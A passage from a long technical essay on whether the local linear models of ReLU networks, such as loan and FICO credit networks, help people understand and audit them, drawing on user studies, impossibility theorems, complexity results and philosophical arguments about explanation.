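One of Hase and Bansal's film reviews shows why knowing the limits of an explanation may not help people predict the network's rating. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor's only condition was the word "bittersweet". The changed review began "A teary film" and contained other odd substitutions. The anchor no longer applied, but participants couldn't tell from that whether the rating would become negative. It did. LIME was no better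 here, because its five weights were all below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91, and so gave no sign that changing those words would reverse the rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw explanations.

A region's borders have the same limitation, since they show where the coefficients stop being valid but not which coefficients apply on the other side.

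The prediction is also almost always the same throughout an anchor, whereas a region has constant coefficients but the decision may change within it. In the loan network, everyone is refused when unit A is off and unit B is on, so the borders of that region work as an exact rule for refusal. The region where both units are on contains both approved and refused applicants. A reader would have to check the borders and then calculate the score there, so regions may not save time as anchors did.

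Stating limits also cannot make a narrow explanation apply more widely. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whose income the model could barely classify. His anchor had nine conditions, and almost any change to his data would have changed the prediction. They suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases, although people could still apply it too widely. In a calculation without participants, the average anchor for a neural network that predicted rearrests covered only 1.1% of test cases. Many regions of the FICO network are at least as narrow, each containing only one training example.

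### The time each condition takes

Lage and colleagues measured how different kinds of complexity slow readers. They wrote rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in an alien's circumstances would affect the result. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other conditions for the analysis.

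Each additional line of rules added about 1 second to the response time, and each additional term in a rule's output added about 2 seconds. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before applying a rule, added about 6 seconds. New concepts had a clear effect in both the food and the medical tasks. According to the paper's text, length had a significant effect only in the food tasks, but the values in its table suggest that the effect was significant in the medical tasks instead.

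None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants slowed down instead of making more mistakes. They also excluded the people most likely to find the rules difficult. Questions about changed circumstances were harder than choosing a recommendation, and participants answered them less accurately in most of the experiments.

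A region's border is more like a new concept than an extra line, because the reader has to calculate a weighted sum to check whether the condition holds. If each border took 6 seconds, ten borders would take a minute before the reader reached the coefficients. This is only a rough guide, and real borders would probably take longer, because the experiment used at most five concepts and none of them required arithmetic.

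People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions appeared inside the rules than when it was named and defined separately. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. An explanation that refers to "unit A" and defines it elsewhere could have the same problem. A designer could avoid this by writing each condition out in full, or by having a computer check all the borders and report only the allowed range for the input the reader wants to change.

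### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

An explanation should also help people notice when a model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction of about $1.5 million was far too high.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's mistaken prediction than people who did not, even though the cause of the mistake was on the screen. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who saw none and were told that it used eight features. On average, participants would have made better estimates by copying the model's prediction.

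The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of the task. Participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the coefficients did not significantly affect how well they corrected the mistakes. Making their own estimates first may have drawn their attention to the odd number of bathrooms.

The fourth experiment tested whether the coefficients had distracted people. Some of its 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again corrected the model less than people who did not. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. For a second apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the result does not rule out a smaller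 effect of the coefficients.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to information overload. The warning does not prove this, because it directed people to consider the unusual layout, which might help with any display. But the experiments show that people can look at a model's coefficients and overlook an obvious problem in the case in front of them. Lage and colleagues also describe a study by Bussone and others in which overly detailed explanations from medical software increased doctors' trust but led to over-reliance.

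An explanation based on regions could include a similar warning when the input's region contains few or no training examples, which Aletheia already counts. But the experimenters wrote their warning for cases where they knew the model was wrong, whereas a nearly empty region does not always mean a bad prediction. In the FICO network, the warning would also appear for most people, who might soon ignore it. Region borders can't replace the warning either, because they show where the coefficients change, and the network can be just as wrong inside them.

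Coefficients can still help someone who examines a model before others use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by looking at the large coefficient for bathrooms and working out where it would lead to a wrong price. A bank's validators could do the same with a region's coefficients. The participants who missed the mistake were instead estimating one price after another.

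### Pictures and substitute readers

The apartment experiments compared two coefficients with eight, which doesn't establish how people would use the 784 coefficients of a small picture or how many pixels an explanation can usefully cover. Nobody would multiply and add that many numbers by hand. A designer would show the coefficients as an image, and the reader would look for shapes in it.

Studies of saliency maps are more relevant. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested maps made with LRP, a method that passes a network's score backwards through its layers to the pixels. The maps helped participants learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new pictures. LRP does not show a region's coefficients, so the study did not test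 them directly. But the coefficients of deep image networks are often noisier than LRP maps, and the study gives little reason to expect them to work better.

People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it. Hase and Bansal found that LIME received the highest average rating on both the income data and the film reviews, although it showed a clear benefit only on the income data. They found no evidence that people predicted the network better when they rated an explanation more highly.

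Researchers can ask language models to make the predictions instead of recruiting people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that these simulators can bypass explanations. If a simulator predicts the right output without relying on the explanation, its success does not show that the explanation was useful. Local linear models pose a further problem because a computer can easily apply 784 coefficients and check every border, but a human reader cannot.

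## Arguments about exact description and understanding

Sudjianto and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the FICO credit data and listed its 7,423 local linear models. The network has 35 inputs, four hidden layers of 40 units and one output, for a total of 6,401 parameters. Each local model has 35 coefficients and a constant, so the list contains 267,228 numbers. That is about 42 times as many as the network has, and almost as many as the roughly 284,000 in the training data.

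Including the borders would make the list much longer. Each of the 160 hidden units contributes an inequality with 36 numbers, so the borders take up to 5,760 numbers for one region and up to 43 million for all the listed regions. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and the 40 from the first layer involve the same flat surfaces in every region. Even so, the list would be enormous, and it would omit every region without training data.

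A long list can be useful. A table of logarithms is much longer than the formula behind it, but it saves the reader a calculation. Supporters of regions can also reply that nobody has to read the whole list, because a reader needs only one entry for each applicant. That entry has 36 numbers, less than 1% as many as the network has.

This reply is good if the reader only wants the coefficients. But someone has to run the network to find out which entry applies, and an entry with all its inequalities has 5,796 numbers, nearly as many as the network itself. Giving only the distance to the nearest border would keep the entry short, but the reader would not know which change to the input leads out of the region.

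A program could also calculate everything in the list from the network's weights, so the list can only help by making some of that information easier to use. Several theorems concern how much a reader can do with the list.

### What the coefficients rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds once the reader has seen the model's output. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the reader already knows. The output for one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the functions that remain form a less complex set.

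They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Calculating it involves drawing inputs at random, labeling each one +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finding the function in the set that best matches the labels. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 if the set always contains a function that matches every label, and 0 if the set contains only one function.

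An explanation can rule out a few functions without reducing the complexity. Suppose the reader knows that the model is a decision tree with at most three levels of splits, and learns that its gradient at the input is zero. This excludes only the trees with a split exactly at that input. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree that fits the random labels just as well, so the complexity does not fall.

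Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is never informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The random inputs will almost certainly differ from the input being explained, so some small ball around that input contains none of them. Any function that fits the labels well can be changed inside this ball so that it equals the true model near the centre and joins smoothly to the original function further out. The changed function has the true model's output and gradient at the input being explained, and it fits the labels exactly as well as before.

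ReLU networks have sharp bends, so this theorem does not cover them directly. But the same argument works if the reader knows only that the model is a ReLU network of unknown size, since a large enough network can have an arbitrarily small region around the applicant. The reader then cannot learn anything about any other applicant from the coefficients alone.

Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions only if the reader already knows where the pieces are. Training determines where a network's pieces are, so someone has to give the reader their borders. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for explanations that include a radius within which the gradient changes only slowly.

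The negative result does not apply if the explanation includes the region's borders. Every function consistent with the explanation must then match the network throughout the region, so it cannot fit random labels there. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation carries to later work, but the calculation is easy in this case. If the model could be any ReLU network with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity falls from 1 to 1 − p, where p is the share of inputs that lie in the region.

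For a region containing one of the 7,900 people in the FICO training data, p is roughly 0.0001, so the complexity falls to about 0.9999 and the explanation is only slightly informative. The largest region in the home-loan network held about 35% of the training loans, which would lower the complexity to about 0.65.

This argument depends on exactness. Günther and colleagues prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if it holds for every case that meets its conditions, but not if it has exceptions. The tree can have exceptions in tiny areas around the random inputs, wherever those inputs fall. A merged linear model that matches the network for only most of a group would fail in the same way.

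This seems too strict. If a rule is right for 99% of the applicants in a group, a loan officer who uses it for a new applicant from that group has a 99% chance of being right. Most people would say the officer has learned something. Readers may also know more than the theorem assumes they do, such as the number of hidden units, and the coefficients might then be informative even without the borders.

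### Checking a lender's explanation

An applicant may doubt that the lender is telling the truth. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who cannot see the model but collects many people's data, decisions and explanations. They define an explanation as a region and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there, so each explanation includes the region's borders.

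The auditor measures how often each simple classifier disagrees with the model inside its region, and estimates the share of explanations for which this rate is above a chosen limit. A lender could reduce the rate to zero by giving each person a region that contains only that person, but such explanations would give no information beyond the decision.

The amount of data an auditor needs depends mainly on λ, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, with fewer than roughly 1/λ cases, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. Their proof constructs models that have noticeably different rates of bad explanations but look the same to an auditor who sees only a few cases per region. They also give a method that needs data in proportion to 1/λ, so auditing is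 feasible when the regions are large.

In the FICO data, at least 88% of people were alone in their region, so an auditor with all the training data would usually have no second case to compare. If a region contains one person in 7,900, finding ten more people in it would take about 79,000 further cases on average. Until then, the lender could invent almost any coefficients that agree with the one known decision.

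High-dimensional data can force regions to be small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either a linear classifier is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 35 inputs, that share is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The regions of a ReLU network are not balls, so they could contain a larger share.

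Borders therefore do not solve the auditor's problem, but more access to the model can. An auditor with the weights can verify a region's coefficients and borders by multiplying a few matrices. An auditor without the weights can still recover the coefficients with the query method of Cong and colleagues, provided they can choose the inputs and see exact probabilities. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that auditors need more access.

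The worst case may also be unusual. *XAudit* (2022) studies how explanations affect the number of queries an audit needs. Its worst-case results are pessimistic too, but in its experiments every type of explanation tested substantially reduced the average number of queries.

### Predicting changes from attributions

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide a score among the inputs, and people often use the shares to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one clinical-trial study, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

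The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference data. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

Two models with a single input x show the problem. The first model's score is −x. The second model's score is x up to x = 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1. Both score 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. If we explain x = 0 with x = 1 as the reference, any complete method gives x a share of 0 − (−1) = 1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 0 lowers the first score and raises the second.

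The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it farther away until the average output gives the desired share. With several inputs, the model can depend on just one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to a single input. For any behaviour near the input and any share, some model therefore has both, so no test based on the shares can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. In the worst case, the test's rates of correctly recognising the two kinds add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

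The argument must assume that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the reader cares about, and that the model could be any of a wide range of piecewise linear functions. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

The coefficients of a region avoid this result because they do not depend on distant reference data. In the example, they are −1 and 1, which correctly distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds at this kind of task if the changes are small enough. The region's borders show how small, which the gradient alone does not. In the second model, the coefficient of 1 holds until x reaches 0.2.

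A reader who knows the coefficient and the border still has to guess the model's scores beyond the border. A third model could have the same coefficient and border as the second and match it up to 0.2, but then keep rising to a score of 1 at x = 1, where the second model's score is −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks. For each data set, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the output with the effect each method implied. On simple tabular data, where the networks used ReLUs, gradients predicted the effects better than SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, every method, including gradients, was close to guessing. The changes were probably too large for the coefficients to remain useful, since the gradients were correct.

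They advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times. A lender who wants to know the score at an income of 0.4 can enter 0.4. Regions can improve on this when the question concerns a range of incomes. A program can follow the score from one region border to the next and find every bend exactly, whereas 20 separate trials might miss a narrow dip.

### The cost of answering questions

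Another way to compare models is by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) does this for neural networks, linear classifiers (perceptrons) and a generalised kind of decision tree, all with yes/no inputs. Two typical questions, both in *Hard to Explain* (2024), are whether some of the inputs are enough to fix the decision whatever the others are, and how many combinations of inputs would change it.

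Suppose a loan applicant asks for the fewest answers they would have to change to be approved. With a linear classifier, changing an answer has the same effect on the score whatever the other answers are, so a computer can make the most helpful changes first until the score is high enough.

The same question, whether any set of answers leads to approval, can be extremely hard for a ReLU network because the network can represent any logical formula. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 if "a or b or not c" is true and 0 otherwise. One more ReLU can check that many such clauses are all true. Some set of answers then leads to approval exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves all such problems efficiently.

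*Even-if Explanations* (2024) also finds that, under standard assumptions, questions about how much an applicant could change without altering the decision are easier to answer for linear classifiers and the tree-like models than for neural networks. But the ranking depends on the question, since counting the combinations that keep a decision the same is hard even for a linear classifier.

Knowing a region's borders helps if the inputs can take any value in a range. Linear programming can then quickly check whether the region contains an input that gets a different decision, as in the search by Woods and colleagues. The problem is hard again if the search has to continue in other regions.

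With yes/no inputs, the borders can make even one region difficult to search. Suppose a network has one hidden unit for each clause of a logical formula, and each unit is on if its clause is true or an extra input y is 1. The network approves everyone with y = 1 and refuses everyone else. An approved applicant is in the region where all these units are on. That region contains a refused applicant only if some set of answers makes every clause true, so finding one means solving the formula. The coefficients alone give an easy answer, which is to change y to 0, but the resulting applicant may be outside the region.

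These are worst-case results. A bank's network may be much easier to analyse than one designed to encode a logical puzzle, and modern programs solve many large problems of this kind. The results also don't measure difficulty for a reader, who may struggle with a list of 160 inequalities that a computer checks instantly.

### Faithful explanations and useful simplifications

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about what an explanation should achieve. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations added afterwards. A model is transparent as a whole if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, and transparent in its parts if a person can understand what each input and weight means.

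A region's linear model may pass both tests for one decision if it has only a few inputs and they are meaningful. But the network has thousands of regions, too many for anyone to work through. Lipton also denies that linear models are always easy to interpret. A large one with heavily processed inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and its coefficients can change sign when someone adds or removes another input, as the earlier example of suppressor variables suggests. Consisting of linear models is therefore not enough to make a ReLU network interpretable, contrary to what Sudjianto and colleagues say.

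In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that explanations should be faithful to the model. An explanation that only approximates a model must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected may not know which ones. She adds that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original.

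Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation of a network could replace it. A region's linear model seems to be an exception, because it is completely faithful within its region but can't replace the whole network. The complete set of regions can replace the network, but it is usually even harder to read. Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead is harder to answer, because logistic regression was good enough for the FICO data.

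A faithful explanation can also be useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the model's output. It is perfectly faithful, but the reader learns nothing from it.

Will Fleisher (2022) defends approximate explanations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Scientists often use models they know to be false in some respects. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature. Fleisher argues that a simplified model of a neural network can help people understand the network in the same way. On this view, three merged groups of home loans could provide more understanding than the 62 exact regions do, just as the gas law provides more understanding than a list of every molecule's position.

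Rudin's supporters could answer that physicists know when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure. A lender often lacks this knowledge about a merged model. In the earlier loan example, the merged model would have approved an applicant whom the network refused, so it could not explain that refusal. Fleisher's argument is stronger when someone wants to understand the network's general behaviour, because a few exceptions then matter less.

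Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing people want to understand limits what they can learn from it more than the model's opacity does. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can contribute to medical understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations, because doctors already have evidence that a mole's appearance is related to the disease.

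Conversely, a lender may know the exact coefficients of every region and still not know why people fail to repay their loans. If the coefficient of income is negative, only evidence about borrowers can show whether that reflects a real pattern or an accident of training. However, a refused applicant usually wants to know about the lender's decision, which requires explaining the network itself, so Sullivan's argument does not make the network's workings less relevant to the applicant.

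### Why this linear model?

For the loan applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4, the coefficient of income is 1. It would be 2 if unit B were off. The applicant could reasonably ask why it is 1 and not 2, and the answer is that their income and debt add up to more than 1. This answer is exact and short, but the applicant will probably want to know why a total of 1 matters. Unit A's condition, that income is higher than debt, is easier to accept as a reason.

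In a deeper network, explaining why a unit is on or off takes much longer. The state of a unit in the fourth layer depends on a weighted sum of the third layer's outputs, which depend on the second layer, and so on back to the inputs. Inside the region, the condition for the unit to be on simplifies to one linear inequality in the inputs. But the inequality's coefficients depend on which earlier units are on, so explaining them means explaining those units' conditions too. In the FICO network, tracing the explanation back to the first layer can involve up to 160 conditions, which takes the reader through most of the network.

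Asking a narrower question can shorten the answer. To explain why an applicant has one set of coefficients rather than a neighbouring region's, it is enough to give the border between the two regions. An applicant who planned to move into the neighbouring region would also need to know this border.

Cheng and colleagues gave REALM an explanatory gate because, in their view, other methods that combine simple models can hide much of the decision in the step that chooses between them. The same criticism applies to a ReLU network. Its local linear models look simple partly because the difficult step of selecting one happens in the hidden units.

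### Short proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues suggest using proof length to measure understanding of a model. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove facts about its behaviour without checking every case, so a shorter proof of an equally strong result would show more understanding.

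Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation and requires no understanding of how the model works. They also wrote many shorter proofs that used what they had discovered about the model's workings. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations that were more faithful to the model gave stronger guarantees.

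The loan network's score, for example, is 2A − B. If an applicant's income is no higher than their debt, unit A is off and the score is −B, which can never be positive, so the lender refuses them. This proof covers two regions without using either region's coefficients. A region-by-region proof would reach the same conclusion, but the reader might not notice that unit A is the reason in both cases.

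The difference is much greater for a large network. Suppose a bank wants to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Checking the sign of a coefficient in every region was feasible for the home-loan network, but the FICO network has about 10⁴⁸ conceivable activation patterns. If income's weights in the first layer and all the weights in later layers were non-negative, a single pass through the weights would be enough, because no unit's output could fall as income rose, and so neither could the score.

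This proof would fail for the loan network, where unit B has a negative weight in the final sum. It should fail, because the coefficient of income is −1 in one region. But a network can have the desired property without weights that allow this proof, and the bank would then need a longer one.

Trained networks rarely have such a tidy structure. Gross and colleagues found that a model's weights contain many small irregularities that do not fit the explanation of how it works. A short proof has to allow for their worst combined effect, so its guarantee can be too weak to be useful. A proof that accounts for every irregularity becomes nearly as long as checking all the cases. Exact regions have the same drawback, because they record every irregularity along with the patterns a reader wants to find.
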